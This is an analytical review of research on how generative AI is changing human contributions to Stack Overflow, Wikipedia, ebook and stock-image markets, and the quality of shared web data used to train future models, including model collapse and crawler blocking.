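Fewer questions would lead to fewer answers even if people were just as willing to answer. Estimates by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues can be used to roughly separate this effect from a drop in answers per question. Relative to the comparison sites, questions fell by about 10% and all posts by 15%. Stack Overflow previously had about 1.28 answers per question, based on counts in Helic and Santos, so answers must have fallen by about 19%. Roughly half of that fall came from fewer questions and half from fewer answers per question.

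The second half could mean that experts were withdrawing, but harder questions also attract fewer answers even when people are just as willing to answer. The split is also uncertain, because the data are consistent with no fall in questions relative to the other sites. In the raw counts, answers per question fell only from 1.28 to 1.25 between the two years that Helic and Santos studied.

Experienced users cut back. People with 11 to 100 earlier posts contributed about 22% less than expected from the comparison sites, and those with more than 100 contributed about 15% less. Both groups reduced their answers more than their questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brought less recognition once fewer developers used the site.

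Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, looked more closely at the site's main answerers, the roughly 2% of users who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT and whose posts were at least 80% answers. Their average number of weekly answers, about 3.8 a year earlier, dropped by about 0.2 when ChatGPT came out and kept falling. The average appears to cover only people active in a given week, so it would miss anyone who left altogether. On the other hand, the study has no comparison group, and people chosen for being unusually active one year tend to be less active the next.

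In the same study, users who had mostly asked questions posted more answers on average after ChatGPT arrived. Kim, Vitale and colleagues suggest that AI helped people who had always wanted to give something back, but their breakdown of this group points mostly to selection. About 7,300 of these users posted an answer in the year before the release, and only about 3,400 did so in the year after. The average rose from 2.2 answers each to 2.7 because many people who had answered only once or twice stopped. The group's total fell from about 16,000 answers to 9,100. Only 611 users started answering for the first time.

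Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland thinks experts leave because AI makes their skill harder to notice. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports his study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Users with high reputations had tended to stay longer than others, but after generative AI tools spread in 2022, they left at an increasing rate and the gap narrowed. Ching calls the cause "signal compression". Once anyone can produce an answer that looks expert, years of learning no longer make a person stand out, so the people who invested most in their knowledge have the most reason to stop contributing.

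The departures are a finding, but the motive is Ching's interpretation, which records of who left can't confirm. Some evidence points the other way. If AI had made novices look like experts, askers should have accepted both groups' answers at more similar rates, but Kim, Vitale and colleagues found that the gap widened. When ChatGPT came out, the share of answers accepted rose by about 2 percentage points for the main answerers and fell by 2 points for those who had mostly asked. Experts may still have felt less visible, or they may have kept answering only the questions they were surest about, which would raise their acceptance rate even if nobody valued them more.

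Some experts were also angry with the company. In June 2023, more than 70% of Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators joined a strike over a policy that stopped them from using AI detectors to remove posts, according to PPC Land. The strike ended in August, after the company agreed to let them remove posts that showed strong signs of AI use. Like the artists on Lofter, the moderators were reacting mainly to how a platform dealt with AI rather than to a drop in attention.

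### Where new experts come from

Easy questions are valuable even apart from their answers because they bring in beginners. Somebody asks a simple question, returns with a harder one, and a few months later answers another beginner. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Junlei Du and colleagues. After ChatGPT's release, a newcomer's chance of still taking part one year later dropped by almost half in the communities whose questions AI handles best, while there was little change among committed regulars.

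A site's core of regular contributors can seem stable for years after fewer newcomers start joining it. Suppose a site has 1,000 regulars, 10% of them leave each year, and 100 newcomers a year become regulars. If the number of newcomers who become regulars drops to 50 a year, the site will still have about 865 regulars after three years, but it will eventually have only 500. Researchers who stopped collecting data after three years could easily conclude that the core was safe.

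However, lower retention may itself partly reflect a change in who joins. Before ChatGPT, many newcomers were learning to program and had a reason to come back. Newcomers now may be working professionals with one unusual problem, who would never have stayed long.

Researchers disagree about whether beginners or experienced users left Stack Overflow first. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose, which suggests that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time posters fell by only 8%, much less than posts by experienced users. The studies define new users differently, so someone who opened an account in 2019 but first posted in 2023 counts as established in the first study and new in the second. They also use different comparisons, so their results could both be right.

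### Reddit and Wikipedia

Burtch and colleagues think Reddit held up because its programming communities are more sociable than Stack Overflow. People go to Reddit to compare careers, complain about their tools and talk to others who share their interests, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for that. Stack Overflow discourages chat and asks users to stick to questions with definite answers, which a chatbot can supply.

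That explanation is plausible, but the Reddit data end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. The total number of posts could also stay steady while experts post less. Research that Kim, Vitale and colleagues review found that newcomers posted more in Reddit communities about factual topics, where AI could help them write, while experts posted less in some communities with many loyal members. Counts from later years would be even harder to interpret, since AI programs can write Reddit posts.

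Unlike contributors to the other two sites, Wikipedia editors don't have to wait for a question. But Wikipedia still needs readers, because somebody has to read an article to notice that it is wrong, and some of those readers become editors. The risk of losing them existed before chatbots. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a "paradox of re-use", in which Google shows facts from Wikipedia in its information boxes, giving people less reason to visit Wikipedia.

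Kim, Vitale and colleagues cite other research which found that after ChatGPT's release, views and edits fell more for Wikipedia articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT could generate. Han and colleagues describe the overall change on Wikipedia as stagnating growth, which is much milder than the collapse of Stack Overflow.

The comparison between articles may overstate the loss of editing. Suppose editors make 100 edits a month to articles that ChatGPT can replace and 100 to articles that it can't. If they move 10 edits from the first group to the second, editing falls by 10% in the first group and rises by 10% in the second. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be a fall of about 20%, even though the total number of edits hasn't changed. Some movement seems likely, since experienced editors told interviewers that AI helped them explore and write about new topics.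 Newcomers struggled more, because other editors rejected AI-assisted edits that broke Wikipedia's guidelines.

### Search summaries and open source

AI summaries in search results could reduce readership on any of these sites. In the field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, the summaries cut clicks on ordinary links by about 40%. PPC Land cites other estimates between 34.5% and 54.6%. Google, however, said in August 2025 that the total clicks it sends to websites were fairly stable.

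Both claims can be true. If summaries appear on a quarter of searches and cut clicks there by 40%, total clicks fall by 10%, and an 11% rise in the number of searches would make up for it. But the extra clicks may not go to the sites that lost clicks. For example, more searches for restaurants won't bring readers to an encyclopedia article on kidney disease.

A fall in clicks also doesn't measure the fall in contributions. On Stack Overflow, visits and posts fell together, but a chatbot can replace both asking and reading, while a search summary mostly replaces reading. Most readers never contribute, and the few who do may be the ones who still click through to check the details. Contributions could therefore fall much less than visits, or only slightly less, and click counts alone can't show which.

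For open-source projects, the Tailwind figures and the experiments by Koren's group show that users are losing contact with maintainers, but not that maintainers are withdrawing. If they are, the first signs should be late security fixes and slower releases.

Other signs are ambiguous. Fault reports might fall because the software has improved, or because AI agents now work around each fault in one user's copy without reporting it. A maintainer who has to read dozens of plausible but useless AI-written changes may also close the project to outside contributions so as to have time to work on it. The project would then lose its future maintainers, even though the current one was putting in as much effort as ever.

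### Sending experts the missing questions

AI companies' logs still contain many of the questions that people no longer post in public. An experiment could use these questions to distinguish a shortage of questions from a shortage of experts willing to answer them. With users' permission, an AI company would forward the questions its model failed to answer to a public site, but only in a randomly chosen half of the site's topics. Kim, Vitale and colleagues propose a similar service that would send stable, well-documented questions to AI and new or disputed ones to people.

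Researchers would then measure how many of the forwarded questions got a correct answer, how quickly, and how much time the experts spent on each. A strong response would mean that experts had mainly lacked questions worth answering, and that routing could restore much of the public record. If the questions went unanswered, the site would need to give experts a better reason to take part.

The same experiment could test two such reasons. The site could tell some experts, again chosen at random, how many people had used their answers, including through a chatbot. This would show them attention they can't see when people use AI. It could give others a badge showing that they had proved their skill in a supervised test, which should have a large effect if Ching is right about signals and little effect otherwise. Judges who didn't know which group each expert was in would have to rate the answers,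 because votes and acceptance depend on who is still on the site to give them.

Researchers would need to follow the beginners who asked forwarded questions for several years to learn whether a public answer still leads people to take part. With fewer than 1,000 questions a month, Stack Overflow may no longer have enough active experts for a trial of this size. Researchers would probably have to invite back people who had left, and could then ask them why they left.

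## Does the quality of published work fall?

People have almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow, but bookshops and image libraries have taken in a large amount of new work since 2022. Much of it was made with AI, and the worry is that the new work is worse.

"Quality" can refer to the average work, the best works, or the value of the whole selection to its users, and none of these shows how hard creators worked. Adding many weaker books lowers the average but leaves the best books as good as before, and readers can still gain if a few of the new books are very good.

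### Three times as many books

The broadest evidence comes from Reimers and Waldfogel, who sampled about 331,000 of the ten million English-language ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Every month, they took up to 160 at random from each of 30 categories, then weighted the results to match the whole market. Their main measure of quality is the number of readers who have rated a book, projected to six years after release. Rating counts are an imperfect stand-in for sales, with a correlation of about 0.6 seven months after release.

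To find AI writing, they ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of the books through Pangram Labs' AI detector. They counted a book as an AI book unless the detector classified its preview as fully human. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that the accuracy of such detectors varies sharply with how someone produced the text. But Pangram's detector flagged almost no books from before 2023, and the share it flagged afterwards closely matches the growth in releases.

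| Year | New ebooks (millions) | With detected AI | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.3 | about 0 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, and AI books account for nearly all of the increase. AI books got 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month, and their average score was about 0.2 stars lower. The average human-written book got about as many ratings as before. So the overall average fell because weaker books were added, and these data show no sign that human-written books got worse.

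In a typical category and month, a larger number of releases made no clear difference to the top 200 books. But when releases in a category doubled, a book ranked below 600th had roughly 2.3 times as many ratings as a book at the same rank before. Readers therefore have many more modestly popular books to choose from, though the top 200 in each category probably include most of what people read.

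### Weaker authors or weaker books?

AI books may do badly because AI makes a book worse or because weaker authors are more inclined to use it. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, using about 9,000 books from eight narrow subcategories, such as women sleuths and US travel. The percentages below are their regression estimates of how many fewer ratings the AI books received.

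| Year | All authors | Same author |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −89% | −35% |
| 2024 | −84% | −30% |
| 2025 | −78% | −29% |

Most of the gap comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. AI use was detected in more than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022, compared with about 10% of the books by authors who had published before. Among those earlier authors, the less successful ones used AI more.

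The remaining gap of about 30% could mean that authors put less care into a book when AI writes part of it. But an author may save AI for projects that matter less, such as a quick spin-off from a series, and those books would have sold poorly anyway. Ratings can't separate these two explanations. The comparison also leaves out authors with more than ten books, so it provides little evidence about people who publish dozens a year.

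Established authors haven't stopped publishing. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every release in the eight subcategories since 2008 and followed authors who had first published between 2010 and 2022. After allowing for how long each group had been writing, they found that these authors' output held steady until mid-2023 and then rose. The latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), adds that the same authors' output of books without AI stayed stable, so their extra books seem to be AI books. In art, by contrast, Kim and colleagues found that illustrators uploaded less.

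### What the extra books are worth

Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of the gain in consumer surplus has changed a great deal. The January 2026 version put the possible gain at a quarter to a half. NBER's 2026 summary of the research, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, gives much smaller figures, and the full revision from May 2026 uses yet another comparison.

| Source | Comparison | Change in consumer surplus |
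|---|---|---|
| Reimers and Waldfogel, January | Long-run effect of AI-era publishing | +25% to +50% |
| NBER | AI-era quality, no extra books | −13% |
| NBER | AI-era quality, actual number of books | about +5% |
| NBER | AI-era quality, three times as many books | about +10% |
| Reimers and Waldfogel, May | All 2025 books against those without detected AI | +7% |

The NBER figures show that the average quality of books can fall while the value to readers of the whole selection rises. If AI had lowered quality without adding books, readers would have lost 13%, but the additional books more than made up for this.

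The January version had no AI detection, so it could only compare books from before and after the arrival of AI writing tools. The May figure is more informative because it isolates the AI books, but it depends on an assumption about how readily readers switch between books, and other plausible assumptions give gains of 3% to 10%. The abstract of the latest revision says only that AI books raised consumer surplus "modestly". All these estimates leave out work that AI competition discouraged.

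### Human authors may be earning less per book

The evidence from genre fiction is less reassuring. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through Pangram's AI detector and matched them to daily Amazon sales. They drew the novels at random from those published between January 2023 and March 2026, after excluding titles that had never sold enough to reach a sales rank of 1.5 million.

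Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the sample but only 11% of revenue in the first 90 days after release, and 10% of the top 5% of sellers. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. AI books sell poorly on average, as Reimers and Waldfogel also found, but there are enough of them to take a noticeable part of the market.

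Chakrabarty and colleagues stress that the number of different books sold per quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. Much of this gap would have appeared without AI. Their sample contains only books released from 2023 onward, so the stock of books would have grown 13-fold by early 2026 even if the number of releases per quarter had stayed the same. Revenue would have grown more slowly than the stock, because older books tend to sell less than new ones.

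Their comparison of each book's launch period avoids this problem. Among books with no detected AI, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genre groups. It rose by 35% in the other group (fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror), where AI had spread latest and least. This pattern suggests that AI books are taking sales from human authors. But revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, and the genres differ in many other ways. The later human-written books may also have come from less popular authors.

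The fall in revenue doesn't contradict the steady ratings that Reimers and Waldfogel found. They looked at every kind of ebook, while Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at self-published fiction, where readers want a constant supply of similar stories. Revenue also depends on prices, so it can fall when an author charges less, even if the book keeps its readers. Lower revenue doesn't mean lower quality, though it may discourage effort on the next novel.

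Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each best-seller consisted of rare phrases, defined as phrases of at least five words that also appear in a handful of existing books but nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. The share was 41.6% for the 200 top-earning AI books and 37.2% for the 200 top-earning books without AI. In 200 prize-winning or nominated literary novels, it was 19.1%. By this measure, AI best-sellers are less original than human ones, but the difference is small compared with the gap between popular genre fiction and the literary novels.

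### Stock images: more, and apparently better

In December 2022, a large stock-image site announced that artists could sell AI images if they labelled them. It continued to ban AI images of real brands, which gave researchers a comparison group. In *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, Goldberg (2026) presents estimates from joint work with Tai Lam that compare changes in subjects where AI images were allowed with changes in branded subjects.

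| | All images | Non-AI images |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Measured quality | +10% | +2% |

"Measured quality" here means a model's prediction of whether an image would sell. Goldberg and Lam (2025) describe the method in an earlier version, *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. They turned each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures what it looks like, and trained the model to predict from those numbers whether the image would sell, using images from before the site admitted AI. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the model scored the sold one higher about 72% of the time.

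A high score therefore means that an image resembles what buyers used to choose. That is a sensible measure for pictures meant to illustrate an article or an advertisement. But the score doesn't account for whether buyers are tired of a look that AI has made common, and it may be inaccurate for images unlike any in the model's training data. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The regressions in the 2025 version put the rises at only about 0.9% overall and 0.2% for non-AI images.

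The 2% rise for non-AI work may not mean that anyone's work improved. The number of non-AI artists fell twice as much as the number of their images, so the artists who left had probably been making fewer images than average. If those artists had made the missing 15% of images and the others changed nothing, the missing images would need to have scored only 11% below average to explain the whole rise.

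The timing fits this explanation. In the 2025 version, the entire rise in the quality of non-AI images happened in the six months between the announcement of the new policy and the date it took effect. Artists were leaving during those months, but they didn't yet face competition from labelled AI images on the site.

Selection could also hide a decline. If the remaining artists spent less time on each image and their work became 1% worse, average quality would still rise if the artists who left had made weak enough work. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow individual artists. Lin did this on DeviantArt and found no clear change in the quality of what a given artist posted.

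The results for buyers are mixed. They bought more images in total, which suggests that many found the AI ones useful. But AI images cluster around similar looks, so a 136% increase in the number of images adds much less variety than the figure implies. Human artists moved into niches, but in the 2025 version, the measured quality of the non-AI images that buyers chose showed no clear change.

### An experiment that measured effort

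Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, directly measured how long artists worked, which sales and ratings don't show, by asking them to record themselves on video. The researchers gave the artists an AI tool to use, and the artists faced no AI competitor. But Reimers and Waldfogel cite the experiment as showing that creators who face competition from AI sacrifice quality.

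The 219 participants, a mix of professionals and art students, each illustrated two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes per picture. Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, the researchers gave 168 randomly chosen participants free access to an image generator, and 79% of them used it. The other 51 again worked without AI. Participants earned a small fee and competed for prizes of up to 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400). Expert judges scored the pictures, and snapshots of the work at 15-minute intervals, from 0 to 100 without knowing how anyone had made them.

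Access to AI cut working time by 24 minutes, or 0.63 standard deviations. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, but this could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.1 to a rise of about 0.4. So although effort fell, there is no sign that average quality did.

The snapshots help to explain why. Artists reached a score of 53 in 15 minutes with AI and in an hour without it. But after about an hour with AI, more work brought no clear improvement. Artists usually stopped once the last 15 minutes had made little difference, about as readily with AI as without it. Despite the paper's title, this suggests that they cared as much about quality as before, although AI had changed how much another 15 minutes would achieve.

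Chen and colleagues emphasise that 36% of the artists produced a worse picture with AI, and that most of these artists also worked for less time. They interpret this as a deliberate sacrifice of quality. But artists' scores vary from one picture to the next even without AI. In the group that didn't use it, the correlation between the first and second scores was only 0.43. If AI had no effect, about half of the artists would have scored lower the second time, so the 36% figure doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's work.

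The time limit may hide some of the loss in quality, though. Without AI, most artists worked until close to the limit, and some would probably have made better pictures with more time. An illustrator with a week to work might lose more by stopping early. The experiment also took place in 2024, and newer image generators may be better at fine adjustments, which improved the pictures very little then.

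None of this tests free-riding. An artist who uses AI to save time can work less and lose nothing. With free-riding, artists work less because other people use AI to imitate their pictures and good work no longer pays as well. No experiment has yet measured working time and quality under those conditions.

### Why books and images may differ

Measured quality fell for books and rose for images, but part of this difference comes from how quality was measured. Reimers and Waldfogel judged books by how many people rated them, while Goldberg and Lam scored images by how they looked. On the image site, sales rose less than the number of images, so sales per image fell by roughly a quarter. A measure based on use, like Reimers and Waldfogel's, would therefore have shown a fall in average image quality.

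The sites also differ in what they accept. Staff at the image site review every submission and reject poor or repetitive ones. Amazon's self-publishing service limits how many books a person can upload in a day, but it has no editors to reject bad manuscripts. A site that accepts everything will have lower average quality than one that screens submissions, even if the same people use the same tools on both.

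A short prompt can produce a usable picture, and a buyer can judge it at a glance. A novel has to stay coherent for hundreds of pages, which was harder for the AI systems of 2023. This difference is probably shrinking, since the ratings gap between AI and human books narrowed each year.

Authors also have more protection from newcomers than stock photographers do. Readers look for the next book by a writer they already like, but someone who needs a picture of a petrol station rarely cares who took it. This may be why photographers left the image site while established authors kept publishing. Reader loyalty protects new authors much less, because they have no following yet.

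### Separating effort from selection

Amazon could find out what AI books are worth to readers by hiding them from a random group of customers for a few months. It already requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, although it doesn't tell readers, and it could use a detector to find undeclared cases. If the customers who couldn't see AI books finished fewer books and cancelled more subscriptions than other customers, the AI books were valuable to readers. If they finished more, the time lost searching through weak books outweighed the extra choice.

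That test would miss any change in what human authors write, because they would still be selling mostly to customers who could see the AI books. To detect such a change, Amazon would have to choose some subgenres at random and hide AI books in them from all customers for several years, leaving them visible in the others. Researchers could then take authors who were already publishing in each subgenre and compare their new books with their earlier ones. Edit histories from authors who agreed to share them would give a rough measure of working hours.

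If the same authors worked fewer hours and wrote worse books where AI books were visible, competition from AI would be reducing both effort and quality. If they worked fewer hours but their books were just as good, they would be saving time, like the illustrators with the AI tool. If neither their hours nor the quality of their books changed, but the average human-written book still got better or worse, the cause would be selection.

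The judges would need to read whole books without knowing who wrote them or when. Sales and star ratings would be poor substitutes, since both depend on what else is for sale. A preview wouldn't be enough, because a tired or discouraged novelist may still polish the first chapter and rush the ending.

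## Does shared data become worse for training AI?

When creators change what they publish, they change the data that future AI models are trained on. This shared data can get worse in three ways. Creators may make less new work, and no firm can buy or recover work that was never made. They may keep working but withhold the results from AI firms. Unlabelled AI-made text and pictures may also get mixed in with human work, which adds to the amount of data but can make it less informative.

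Data can be useful to readers but poor for training. An AI-written page about descaling a kettle may give someone the instructions they need, yet add almost nothing to the next model's training because it repeats what an earlier model had already learned.

### How model collapse works

Unlabelled AI output could lead to model collapse, because new models would partly learn from the output of earlier ones. Suppose a program learns one feature of human writing, such as how formal it is, from 100 texts. It fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the 100 values and draws 100 new values from it. The next program fits a curve to the new values, and so on.

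Each program estimates the variance, which measures how spread out the values are, by averaging the squared distances of its 100 points from their mean. Points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so the estimate is 1% too low on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

A few runs that keep unusually high variance raise that average. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left. The centre of the curve also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so the last program produces a narrow range of styles that may be far from the human average.

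Fresh human data prevents most of this. The next table gives the expected long-run variance when some of the 100 texts in each round come from people.

| Human texts in each round | Long-run variance, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

These figures assume that the human texts are a random sample of how people write. If the writers with the most unusual styles are the ones who stop publishing, the fresh data will be too narrow as well.

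Rare material disappears first. A fact that appears in one document in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand documents. If it is absent, later models can't learn it from the output of a model trained only on that sample.

### What happens when developers keep the original data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published the first widely known result in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They proved that in a chain of bell curves like the one above, the variance eventually falls to zero, even with a formula that corrects the 1% bias. They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next one, and repeated this for several generations. The later models were worse at predicting real text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance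 fell only slightly.

Developers normally keep their old data, though. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares adding to the data in each round with replacing it. In the bell-curve example, adding 100 new points each round reduces the variance by 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. The losses shrink because the new points are a smaller share of the total each time. The total loss never exceeds about 1.6%, however many rounds there are.

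Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar limit on the error of a simple statistical model. In their experiments with small language models, error rose when new data replaced old data but not when it accumulated. An image model trained on accumulated data still lost some variety, and its faces no longer seemed to have details such as glasses. The "original" data in the language experiments consisted of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these experiments test the effect of repeated training better than they test the loss of human writing.

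Even when the damage is limited, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes research on "strong model collapse", in which even a small share of synthetic (AI-made) data eventually stops a model from improving as its training set grows. For example, if 10% of the data is off by one unit in the same direction, the average is off by 0.1 units, and collecting more of the same mixture won't fix it.

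Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence against collapse because error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that predictions of catastrophe mostly rely on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all the old data. They are more worried about the loss of rare cases, which average scores can hide.

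Newer work considers models that learn from each other, as happens when several firms' models train on web data that includes each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) proves for a broad class of statistical models that error stays under control if every model gets information from a reliable source, directly or through other models. A model that learns from others can collapse if it has no such connection.

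Experiments with mixed data are broadly consistent with this. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models maintained their performance with 10–20% synthetic data over one to three rounds. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), diffusion models, which are commonly used to generate images, produced stable output when 90% of the data in each round was fresh. Neither result gives a safe limit for the web, where AI text goes through many more rounds and nobody controls the mixture.

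### How much of the web AI has written

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive that many AI developers use. Their estimate, the best currently available, is that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

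| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central to the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure of 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. Both studies use Common Crawl and versions of the same AI detector, so much of the gap probably comes from how they treat lightly edited text and correct the detector's mistakes. Pew also found signs of AI in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure matters more for the future because it measures what people are adding to the shared data. Both studies probably underrepresent work behind paywalls and logins, which Common Crawl can't collect.

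The share of AI text online doesn't measure how much information shared data has lost. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) that 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Text on these sites was 33% more alike in meaning than text on other sites. Some of that similarity may come from the topics people use AI to write about, such as products for sale.

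Dolezal and colleagues found no significant evidence that more AI text was associated with more factual errors or less variety in style. But they compared only 33 monthly samples, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.35 to be statistically significant, and they could easily have missed a modest decline in accuracy.

AI can also make a dataset more varied without making it more informative. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that AI rewrites sometimes made news coverage more varied, but one model's rewrites left out names of people, places and organisations at more than twice the rate of human adaptations. A future model trained on such rewrites could learn new ways to phrase a story but would learn less about what happened.

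### Variety on Unsplash

Shared data can lose variety even if nobody adds AI work to it. Photographers on Unsplash uploaded less after the site released some of their pictures for AI training. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* reports new estimates that, over three years, the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%.

These changes in variety and novelty are much smaller than the fall in uploads by the affected photographers. An earlier version of *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* attributes the changes mostly to who was still contributing, not to individuals changing their style. It measured variety and novelty by comparing the images' keywords, which is a crude method because two pictures both labelled "mountain" and "snow" may have little else in common.

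Some of the pictures missing from the shared data still exist. According to Esade, photographers whose work was in the AI dataset were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, whose terms prohibit AI training. Their new work may be as varied as before, but AI firms can't legitimately train on it.

### Sites that shut out crawlers

Website owners can withhold their pages by listing unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt. In August 2023, OpenAI explained how to block its crawler, GPTBot. The number of sites with rules for GPTBot rose from zero to almost 125,000 that month and reached 578,000 by November, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025). Two years later, 10.6% of the million most popular sites blocked GPTBot completely, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

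Blocking is far more common among sites that pay people to write. Of almost 100 leading British and American news sites, 79% blocked at least one AI training crawler (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*), compared with 3.2% of 569 startup companies' sites (*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). Newspapers are trying to sell the text itself, whereas software companies usually want AI systems to know about their products.

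Blocking therefore changes the mix of pages that remain. If 24 of every 100 pages contain AI text and 10 of the other 76 become unavailable, the AI share rises to 27% with no new AI pages. The loss is greater if the missing pages contain original reporting.

These counts overstate the loss in some ways. A site that blocks one crawler may admit others, and a block doesn't erase the copies that AI firms already have. Some news sites block every AI crawler except that of a firm that has paid for a licence, so their work is still available for training, but only to that firm. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, though there is some evidence that blocking limits their reach. On the network of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, GPTBot visited 35% of sites one year and 29% the next, while more customers blocked it.

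People who can't afford licences may lose the most. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it checked block Common Crawl's crawler, more than block any other crawler. A large AI firm can pay a newspaper directly, but a university team that relies on Common Crawl's free archive may lose the material.

### Paying people and getting AI answers

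Developers also pay people to write examples, label data and say which of two AI answers is better. They need human judgement for this work, so it does particular damage when workers submit answers from AI. Wu and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that AI text had already entered data from paid online workers. Workers who earn a fixed sum per task have an obvious reason to let a chatbot do it, as do people who fill in paid surveys.

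A minority of AI answers can reverse a result. Suppose 40% of people prefer the first of two poems, but a chatbot picks it 80% of the time. If 30% of the paid raters submit the chatbot's answer, the first poem gets 52% of the votes. The developer would then train the next model towards a taste most people don't share. Asking more raters wouldn't help unless the developer could identify the AI answers.

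This kind of contamination may matter more than a much larger amount of AI text on the web, because developers can easily discard a bad web page, but they often use human ratings to decide what counts as good.

### Filtering, buying and making data

AI models kept improving through 2026, even as AI-generated text spread faster across the web, so damage to shared data hasn't stopped progress. It may still have slowed progress, because more computing power and better training methods could hide the effect of poorer data.

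Developers can limit the damage mainly by filtering web data, buying human work, or making their own data in a controlled way.

Even an imperfect filter removes most AI text. If 24% of pages contain AI text, and a filter removes 90% of those and 1% of the human pages, the AI share falls to about 3%. However, a filter that mistakes unusual human writing for AI text would also remove some of the rare material that most needs protection.

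Developers can also use AI to improve human data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third AI-rewritten web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on ordinary web text alone. Rewritten text alone gave no such advantage, and AI-written textbooks alone did worse than web text.

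The difference may be due to rewrites keeping much of what a person wrote, while the textbooks started from little more than keywords. But the study covers only one round of training on synthetic data, so it doesn't show what would happen if the resulting models generated the training data for the next ones.

*It's All Training* (2026) took this much further by turning 58,698 Wikipedia articles into questions, answers and worked reasoning totalling almost 80 billion tokens (short pieces of text). On multiple-choice tests, a small model trained only on this material scored 16–17 percentage points higher than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents. But it scored well below other small models on some tests of broad knowledge, because the starting articles covered so little of the web.

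This is impressive evidence that developers can do more with less human text, but the method still relies on a lot of human writing. Volunteers wrote the Wikipedia articles, and the programs that produced the questions and answers had learned from a leading AI model. That model was presumably trained on far more human writing than 58,698 articles.

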